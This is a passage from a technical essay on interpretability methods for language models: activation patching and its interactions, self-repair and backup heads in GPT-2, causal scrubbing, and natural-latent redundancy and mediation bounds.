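$\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the strongest curvature in any direction. On bits, the OR gate equals $X_1 + X_2 - X_1X_2$ and the AND gate equals $X_1X_2$. Their mixed second derivatives are −1 and 1, and each input moves by 1, so the formula reproduces the interactions above, and the bound holds with equality.

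The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the two inputs, or if their effects add. It should therefore be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by ranking all the heads by noising and again by denoising. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the prompt used new names and repeated none of them. The correlation of 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium, mentioned earlier, was for this second kind of corruption. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.10 on a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year.

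A researcher could make the two measures agree by using very similar prompts, but would then miss part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 in noising, but when they used new names, one ranked second.

Interaction is also largely absent from some of the models researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method that finds the right components in compiled models may therefore still fail in a trained model, where components often substitute for each other.

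The name-copying head described earlier, which has a large effect in denoising but a small one in noising, is L9H9 in GPT-2 Small (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). Its interaction has the same sign as an OR gate's. L9H9 ranks first of the model's 144 heads in denoising but twelfth in noising, so a researcher who relied on noising would seriously underestimate the head that can do the most on its own to favor the right answer.

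Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit for this task, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't an artefact of averaging. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain it. Replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, because these heads are then pushing the model towards the wrong name. Any single number for their influence on the output would therefore be misleading, even before we try to measure how far apart they are from each other.

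### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed functional redundancy in language models when removing components did less damage than expected. *Interpretability in the Wild* described a circuit in which three "name mover" heads, including L9H9, copy the right name to the output. After the researchers removed all three, other heads did much of the copying, and the researchers labelled eight of these "backup name movers".

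McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation, now usually called self-repair, between whole layers. When they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would have given the models an obvious reason to learn spares. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a test of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Across several model families and sizes, models partly compensated when many of the heads in later layers were individually disabled, but rarely did so fully.

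Much of this compensation comes from heads that aren't spares. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair on indirect object identification to two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that normally work against the right answer. They attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Without the name movers, they attend to that name less and suppress it less, so its logit falls less than it otherwise would. A head that suppresses a name may reveal which name it is just as clearly as a head that promotes it. If so, the suppressing and promoting heads carry redundant information about the name, even though their effects on the answer are opposite.

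Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works more like releasing a brake than switching on a spare. They gave four models true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually from their ordinary value towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of later components at each step. They write the position on this scale as a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the ordinary value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. A component's contribution follows a straight line:

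$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A spare that switches on only after a loss would instead contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they offset the core neurons even when nothing is broken. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. In GPT-2's name-identification circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the same law, and all seven had negative slopes. But the main experiments cover only one-word true-or-false verdicts, and they use components chosen to have weights that already pointed to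 words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 negative slopes to 16 positive ones may not hold elsewhere.

If this account is right, the amount of self-repair a researcher measures depends on the replacement value. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a dose that depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt.

Self-repair is a smaller problem for measuring nearness between components than for measuring importance to the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two forms of redundant causation using an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, either one alone would have broken the bottle. This is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, it prevents Billy's from breaking the bottle, which is preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption.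 In that case the first component affects the second's contribution, and often its activation too. A researcher who patches a name mover and records a later backup head can then detect the connection without removing anything else.

The OR gate with copied inputs is a case of overdetermination. Like duplicate heads in the same layer, its inputs count as infinitely far apart when distance is measured by influence. For someone choosing distant variables, this is the more dangerous form of redundancy. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of true overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that the effects of parallel causes would usually add up. Partial overlap does occur. On the year task in GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the MLP of layer 1 lowered the readout by 0.374, and removing the MLP of layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered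 it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, but each still has a clear effect when removed alone, so patching one layer at a time would detect both.

### Finding which component backs up which

A negative interaction shows that a component matters less when the rest of the network is running normally. It doesn't show which other component makes it dispensable. For this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a cross-interaction between two particular components $A$ and $B$, where $Y_A$ is the readout after noising $A$, $Y_{AB}$ after noising both, and $Y_\varnothing$ after noising neither:

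$$xINT(A, B) = Y_A + Y_B - Y_{AB} - Y_\varnothing$$

This is how much the noising effect of $A$ grows once $B$ is gone. For the OR gate it is $1 + 1 - 0 - 1 = 1$, because noising $X_1$ has no effect until $X_2$ is gone. Redundancy therefore makes the cross-interaction positive but the ordinary interaction negative. The two numbers differ only in sign when there are two components, but they can be completely different in a network with many, as the table shows for six of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The first four behave most like name movers.

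| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model | Noising effect | Growth in noising effect once the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.017 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.097 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 0.009 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.260 |
| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.596 |

The first four heads all have clearly negative interactions, but for three of them, removing the name movers makes almost no difference. L10H2 has a weaker interaction, yet its effect grows sixfold. L11H2 has almost no interaction, yet it changes from harming the answer to helping it. A researcher who used the sign of the interaction to look for redundancy would pick the wrong heads.

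A positive sign is no more reliable. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions, and so do the two heads that suppress the right answer. The detecting heads rely on intermediate heads to pass on what they find, so they matter less when an intermediate head is removed. Removing an intermediate head also makes the suppressing heads less harmful, and removing the intermediate head L8H6 halves the harm they do. A single number per head cannot distinguish a detecting head that needs the intermediate heads from a suppressing head that they trigger.

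Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, were more successful at finding the backup heads. They measured the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads, one at a time, both from the intact model and with the three name movers already removed. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew gave an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the growth was specific to the name movers, they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

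Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same individual effect of zero. They differ only once the primary component is gone. GPT-2's backup heads, however, are not perfectly dormant. Together they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterward, which fits the idea that much of self-repair builds on connections that are already active. Their contribution is important, since removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, and holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered it by another 0.57.

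The high AUROC is hard to reconcile with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that three backup heads barely respond to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero and measured changes in the whole distribution over next tokens, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from another prompt and measured the logit difference. If the amount of compensation depends on the dose, the two procedures might identify different backups, but neither paper tests this explanation. Gong and colleagues' measure is also less accurate elsewhere. It agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

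### Patching groups, and the cost

Noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing both, and Mueller agrees. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify the edges in a circuit. They run an existing circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising. They assign edges that appear only in the denoising circuit to OR gates, edges that appear only in the noising circuit to AND gates, and edges that appear in both to what they call ADDER gates, where contributions add.

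The procedure roughly doubles the computation, which is reasonable, and finds connections that noising alone misses. In GPT-2 Small, deleting the combined circuits damaged performance more than deleting noising circuits with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits presumably left out fewer of the spares. In the name-identification task, the OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, while the AND gates combined heads with different functions. Heads with the same function probably also share information, so heads that are redundant in one sense may often be redundant in the other, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the shared information.

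Their classification depends on the two circuits having about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will misclassify them as AND edges. The theory also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, which is rarely true of a gate deep inside a network.

A more basic problem is that single patches miss some redundancy whether they noise or denoise. In the earlier network that takes the majority of three copies of a bit, noising one copy has no effect because the other two still form a majority, and denoising one has no effect because a single 1 is not a majority. The interaction is therefore also zero.

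More generally, suppose the output is 1 if at least $k$ of $n$ copies are 1. A researcher has to noise $n-k+1$ copies together, or denoise $k$ together, to see any effect. A single patch is enough when denoising an OR gate ($k = 1$) or noising an AND gate ($k = n$). When $k$ is between 1 and $n$, only group patching reveals the connection, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which components form the group. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. In a larger model, even an exhaustive search over groups of three would be impractical.

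Testing every pair would also leave some relationships ambiguous. In the example with three copies, $X_1$ and $X_2$ need each other if the third copy is 0, but each can replace the other if the third copy is 1. A single signed score for the pair must either average these cases or reflect only one of them. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Some standard scores are zero for every pair, which hides the dependence. Others are plus or minus a quarter for each pair, which makes a three-way effect look like several two-way ones.

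Aghilar and colleagues propose recording how much a component improves the output in every context, where a context is a choice of which other components keep their real values. A component's redundancy is its benefit when it acts alone minus its smallest benefit in any context. Its synergy is its largest benefit minus its benefit alone. If the other inputs are 0 when absent, $X_1$ has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0 under OR, and the reverse under AND. When the output is a majority vote of three copies, $X_1$ has a benefit of 0 alone, 1 with one other copy, and 0 with both. Its redundancy is therefore 0, even though any one of the three copies is dispensable. Their separate scores for pairs detect both the redundancy and the synergy between copies, because they take the strongest value of each over all contexts instead of adding the two up.

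The full calculation needs $2^n$ contexts, which is 1,024 for the ten heads tested in GPT-2 and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads. Any study of a whole model therefore has to rely on sampling or on a good guess about which components belong together.

Gong and colleagues' approach avoids this growth because it needs only two additional runs per candidate for each prompt. But someone has to supply the primary components to remove. For an OR gate, denoising can identify the first component, and removing it then exposes the other. This doesn't work for a majority of three, because every component looks irrelevant when patched alone.

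Testing the redundancy condition for a natural latent requires none of these combinations. A researcher only has to estimate, from ordinary runs, how well each chosen variable predicts the latent, so ten variables require ten estimates. Group patching is useful earlier, for checking that two regions of a network are far apart. The researcher can patch the whole first region at once, in both directions, and record the second, instead of searching through every subset of the first. This catches any joint effect of the components in the first region, unless their separate effects cancel. It can still miss an influence that depends on copies elsewhere in the network, for example if the first region contains only one of the three copies in a majority vote.

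## Causal scrubbing as a test of a proposed latent

A researcher can test a proposed latent, a variable that several components are thought to share, by fixing its value and letting everything else vary. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), does this inside a running network by swapping activations between inputs on which the latent has the same value. If the network's behaviour depends only on the latent, its performance should not change.

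### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis. It consists of a graph of the network's actual computation, a simpler graph that a person can understand, and a map that pairs each node of the simpler graph with a piece of the network. If the hypothesis is correct, each paired piece carries the information its node computes, and the unpaired pieces do not matter.

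In an example from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Piece A records whether the first number is greater than 3, piece B does the same for the second, and piece D combines the two with OR. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent for A because the first number is greater than 3 in both, so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should make no difference. A fourth piece, C, is irrelevant, so its activation can come from any input.

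The algorithm makes all such replacements at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. For each paired piece that feeds the output, draw another input on which the piece's node has the same value as on the reference.
3. Use this new input as the reference for the pieces further back, and continue until reaching the network's input.
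4. For unpaired pieces, use activations from a random input, the same one for all those that feed a given piece.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, score it against the original answer, and average over many references.

With (5, 6, 7) as the reference, the second step might draw (1, 9, 2) for D, since at least one of its first two numbers is also greater than 3. A must then get an input whose first number is at most 3, such as (2, 8, 8), and B must get one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 4, 1). In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a single run combined up to 51 inputs. The algorithm visits a piece once for every path from it to the output, so the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

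Redwood Research swaps in activations from real inputs instead of zeros or averages because an unpaired piece may still supply something the network needs on every input. The hypothesis implies only that the piece's variation from one input to the next is irrelevant, and a swap tests exactly that.

### Parentheses and repeated text

The first experiment used a transformer with three layers of two heads each that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Under the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and a third, which in effect reads the string from right to left, checks that every opening parenthesis is closed later. Redwood Research scored hypotheses on a scale from 0%, the network's loss when the answers are shuffled at random (4.30), to 100%, its ordinary loss (0.0003).

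This broad hypothesis recovered 93%. Adding details of how the first two heads obtain their information lowered the score to 88%, adding details for the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they can fail in more ways.

A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a model could get by ignoring its input. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always predicted a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. The score looks high because 0% is set by the loss of a network that is confidently wrong much of the time. The scrubbed network was still right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

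The second experiment was on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. According to *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, feeding these heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are percentages of this gap. The first three columns show the scores when one input of the induction heads is restricted, and the last shows the scores when all three are.

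| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings for queries and values, one previous-token head for keys | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also four first-layer heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
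| Three of those heads, simplified, for queries only | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The first row is close to the standard account of induction heads and explains only about a third of their contribution. Much of the improvement came from heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The last hypothesis treats these heads as if they attended only to the current token. The researchers preferred this hypothesis to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific.

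In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores, which is 36% for the first row. If errors compounded this way more generally, a hypothesis with ten parts that each scored 95% would score about 60% as a whole. A low total may therefore reflect many small errors or one large one.

### What a score leaves open

Redwood Research describes some limits on which swaps are possible. Causal scrubbing treats two inputs as equivalent only if the feature has exactly the same value on both, which is awkward for continuous quantities. The dataset must also contain other inputs with that value. If a feature is so specific that only one text has it, that text can be swapped only with itself, and the hypothesis passes trivially.

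Features that nearly always occur together are also hard to separate. In the parenthesis experiment, a version without the check for an opening parenthesis at the start scored 88%. That score didn't show that the check was missing, and the researchers knew to look for it from earlier work on the same network.

A false hypothesis can score better because of what it leaves out. For example, if heads that suppress the right answer only do harm on the inputs under study, scrubbing them improves performance and can hide the loss caused by the hypothesis's other mistakes. Independent swaps can also reduce noise. If two terms of a sum have the same random error, with variance 1, the error of the sum has variance 4. Drawing the terms from different inputs makes their errors independent and reduces the variance to 2, so the scrubbed network may do better because the hypothesis left out a correlation.

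Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for failures of causal scrubbing in artificial graphs whose workings they knew. The method could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but it accepted some false ones when improvements on some inputs cancelled losses on others. It also can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same result, such as two sorting algorithms, if the hypothesis treats the whole procedure as one node. Breaking the procedure into steps solves this problem.

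Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add to a hypothesis the details that change its score most. This would expose omissions that happen to improve the score, but the proposal still lacks a way to combine hypotheses that divide the network differently.

The researchers who proposed causal scrubbing became less sure how to read its scores. In the discussion under the post, one of them regretted having thought "loss explained" had a clear meaning, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Buck Shlegeris commented that the metric was the most reasonable one available but that its results were mainly negative. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris suspects that few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, though a reply lists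 several successful uses on toy models.

### A bound from the mediation error

For a simple kind of hypothesis, an elementary derivation connects scrubbing to the mediation condition. Take components $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ that do not influence one another, and a candidate latent $\Lambda$ that has a definite value on every input. Let the readout $f$ depend only on the $X_i$ and $\Lambda$. Now draw a reference input, and replace each $X_i$ independently with its value on another input that has the same $\Lambda$. The result is a sample from

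$$Q = P[\Lambda]\prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$$

This is the distribution against which the mediation error is measured, so $\epsilon = D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, where $P$ describes the ordinary runs. If the readout's highest and lowest possible values differ by $B$, its mean can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, with $\epsilon$ in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). Therefore

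$$\big|E_Q[f] - E_P[f]\big| \le B\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $B = 1$, scrubbing can change the mean readout by at most 0.1. A larger change would mean that the mediation error exceeds 0.02 nats. More generally, a change of $\delta$ implies an error of at least $2(\delta/B)^2$.

The bound does not apply directly to Redwood Research's scores. A few confident mistakes can raise their loss greatly, and the loss has no upper limit, so $B$ is infinite. Accuracy would be a better readout, since it lies between 0 and 1. Their hypotheses also have several levels, and the activations that reach the upper levels follow $P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$ only if the lower levels are right.

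The bound can also fail when the score is loss or accuracy, because both compare the output with a label that stays with the reference input. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins, so a constant $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation condition exactly. The network outputs $X_1$, which is also the right answer. Scrubbing lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though the bound on the change is zero. The swap breaks the connection between $X_1$ and the label, which the mediation error over $X_1$ and $X_2$ doesn't include. The bound holds again if the label depends only on $\Lambda$, or if the researcher includes the label among the variables that $\Lambda$ has to separate.

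Comparing two versions of the test also removes the label's effect. In the first, all the $X_i$ come from one other input with the same $\Lambda$. In the second, each comes from a different such input. Both break the connection to the label, but only the second breaks the connections among the components. The difference between the two mean readouts is therefore at most $B\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, whatever the label depends on. In the coin example, accuracy is 50% in both versions, so the test correctly gives no evidence against the constant latent.

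### How a wrong latent can pass

The converse of the bound fails. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the same fair coin flip, let $\Lambda$ be a constant, and let the readout be $X_1$. Scrubbing replaces one fair coin flip with another, so the mean stays at one half. But the constant accounts for none of the one bit of information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, so the mediation error is one bit.

Comparing the readout input by input does not solve this. The readout changes on half of the inputs, but it would also change that often if the coins were independent and the constant were the right latent. The test needs a readout that depends on how the components vary together. If the readout is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree and 0 otherwise, scrubbing lowers its mean from 1 to 0.5. This drop of 0.5 is close to the maximum of 0.59 that the bound permits.

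To test mediation itself, a researcher could train a classifier to distinguish real combinations of activations from scrubbed ones and use its answer as the readout. In the coin example, the best classifier is right 75% of the time when half of the combinations are real. Doing better than chance would be evidence that the activations share information that $\Lambda$ leaves out, even if the network never uses that information. If the classifier did no better than chance, that would be weaker evidence that $\Lambda$ leaves nothing out, because a better classifier might succeed.

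Scrubbing does not test redundancy. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a fair coin flip that $X_2$ copies, while $X_1$ is independent noise that the readout ignores. Replacing $X_1$ does not change the output, and the mediation condition holds exactly. But $X_1$ gives no information about $\Lambda$, so the redundancy condition fails by a full bit. A latent can also pass because it contains too much information. If $\Lambda$ identifies the entire input, each component can be replaced only with its own value, so the score is perfect even if no single component determines $\Lambda$.

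Swaps that should change the output can catch some of these cases. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability. The theory uses interchange interventions, in which a researcher changes a variable in the simple graph, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. A noise component paired with $\Lambda$ would fail this test because swapping it has no effect, but so would a perfect copy of $\Lambda$ that the network does not need, like one input of the OR gate discussed earlier. The direct test for redundancy is still to predict $\Lambda$ from each component separately.

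### Redrawing a variable from the others

The theory of natural latents has its own form of resampling, and it is easy to confuse with scrubbing. The two draw a component's new value from different distributions:

$$\text{scrubbing: } X_i' \sim P[X_i \mid \Lambda] \qquad\qquad \text{natural latents: } X_i' \sim P[X_i \mid \text{all other } X_j]$$

Causal scrubbing requires a proposed latent $\Lambda$ and destroys every correlation that $\Lambda$ does not explain. Redrawing one variable given the others requires no proposed latent, and it preserves the information that the variable shares with the others while replacing the rest. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ copy the same coin flip, scrubbing with a constant $\Lambda$ makes them disagree half of the time, whereas redrawing $X_1$ given $X_2$ always restores its original value.

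In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth repeats this step many times, redrawing one variable after another, and defines redundant information as whatever survives. Information can survive indefinitely only if every redraw preserves it perfectly. With a coin and a perfect written record of it, each redraw gives the same value as before. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 20 redraws the current value matches the original record only 50.6% of the time.

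Many imperfect copies can preserve information for a long time. If $n$ people measure a stick, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, one round of redrawing the length and all the measurements moves their average by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. After $T$ rounds the average has drifted by about $\sigma\sqrt{T/n}$, which is small when $T$ is much smaller than $n$. In an infinite system, the result therefore depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth leaves this unresolved and describes the proofs as having a physicist's level of rigour.

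The main result is that variables far apart in a system become independent given a latent, the information that resampling preserves. This strengthens the Telephone Theorem because the same latent works for every sequence of nested Markov blankets. A researcher could define the latent before deciding what "far" means, and would need a distance only to identify which variables the latent makes independent. But the procedure is hard to use on a network because precisely recorded activations usually determine one another. Resampling one activation then changes nothing, so all information counts as redundant unless the researcher rounds the activations or adds noise.

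One round of resampling can be enough to produce a usable latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* redraws every variable once, each given the original values of all the others, and takes the full set of new values as the latent $X'$. With at least three variables, $X'$ is close to the best possible, in the sense that if any latent has errors $\epsilon_{med}$ and $\epsilon_{red}$, the errors of $X'$ are at most $9\epsilon_{med} + 7\epsilon_{red}$. Redundancy here requires only that each variable give nearly as much information about the latent as all of them together, not that it determine the latent.

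A numerical check used 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's variation. The redundancy error was 2.131 bits for $X'$ and 2.139 bits for the quantity itself, and the mediation error of $X'$ was 0.001 bits. Because the redundancy error of $X'$ is so large, any latent that mediates perfectly in this system must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. The calculation rules out every perfectly mediating latent with a smaller error at once, whereas scrubbing can count against only one candidate at a time.

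The weaker redundancy condition allows stochastic latents, which contain randomness of their own. For example, a latent could consist of the temperature of a gas and an unobserved coin flip. Every chunk of the gas gives as much information about this pair as all the chunks together, but no chunk determines the coin. Such a latent has no definite value on a given input, so scrubbing cannot use it. It therefore matters whether a good stochastic latent guarantees a good deterministic one.

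Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this, using a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). According to that theorem, redrawing the latent from $X_1$ alone raises its redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found distributions that exceed this limit, and then a family in which the ratio of the new error to the old grows without bound. The proof relied on an approximation to the KL divergence that fails when some probabilities are close to zero. A similar result holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions.

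In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, written with the help of language models and checked by computer in Lean. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Contributors soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and proved a version for any number of variables. They also showed that the constant cannot be below 1.948. A stronger statement, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, is false.

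A constant of 96 is still too large for most practical uses. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. When two components share less than 0.96 bits of information, a constant latent also meets this bound, because its only error is the information they share.

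## Choices that change the measured distance

To measure distance with a patching experiment, a researcher must first choose the components to patch, the replacement activations, the readout and the prompts. Some of these choices change the result slightly, while others can turn a short distance into an infinite one.

### Which variables count as components

*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the first choice with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Each position reveals the sign of the other, so the positions contain redundant information. Describing the same state by the particles' centre of mass and the separation between them removes this redundancy. In a numerical version, the centre and the separation are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. The two positions have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.74 bits of information,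 whereas the centre and the separation share none. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory of natural latents doesn't determine which is right.

Influence also depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations. Suppose a layer doubles its first coordinate and leaves its second unchanged. Neither coordinate affects the other, so they are infinitely far apart. If a researcher rotates both the input and output axes by 45 degrees, a unit change in either new coordinate changes the other by 0.5, so the distance between them is 0.69.

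In a transformer, the researcher can choose heads, neurons or learned features as the components. The architecture separates the heads, and an MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, so both choices have some basis in the network's design. Learned features are directions that a researcher fits to the activations, as in the Local Interaction Basis, which tried to derive the axes from the network's sensitivities. Treating a head's whole output as one component avoids choosing axes within it, since rotating a vector doesn't change its length, but it combines all the signals the head carries.

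*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that show how much the choice can matter. Both take two pairs of bits and output 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. In the first circuit, $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ does the same for the second pair, and the output is 1 when $B_1 = B_2$. In the second, $D_1$ is the same as $B_1$, but $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies $D_2$. Each circuit's values can be translated into the other's without loss, because $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1 = D_2$. Yet flipping $B_1$ always flips the output, while flipping $D_1$ never does. Imitating a change to $B_1$ in the second circuit requires replacing the function that computes $D_2$ as well as setting a value.

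### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers often have to translate a network's activations before they can find a meaningful variable. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on a version of this equality task, no sets of neurons matched the variables of the first circuit, but directions in a rotated layer did. This raises the question of how flexible such a translation may be.

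Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative without some limit. In their setting, a researcher trains an invertible "alignment map" from a layer's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in a proposed algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values on another input, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

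According to the theorem, some map achieves a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
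5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice. Intuitively, an activation that identifies its input also determines the value of any variable in the algorithm. An unrestricted map can therefore group activations by that value and send each swapped combination to an activation that gives the required output, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

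Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and on indirect object identification their non-linear maps achieved perfect scores on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the equality task, linear maps made the variables look hard to reach in the third layer, but non-linear maps removed this difference between layers. A claim about where a variable is, and so about what it is near, can therefore depend on the map.

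One reply is to test whether the maps generalize. The maps for indirect object identification failed when the training and test prompts used different names, which suggests that they had memorized the training names. Geiger and colleagues also accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are permitted, and they propose judging such claims by how well they support generalization and prediction.

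Another reply is to permit only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply, but these can still make a variable appear to have an effect it lacks. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction in the same layer makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Take a masculine and a feminine subject, both singular, with activations $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ on these two axes. If a researcher patches only the component along the diagonal between the axes from the feminine activation into the masculine one, the masculine activation becomes $(0, 0.5)$ and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing. Patching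 both axes together would have left the second value at −0.5, so the error comes from patching only the diagonal component.

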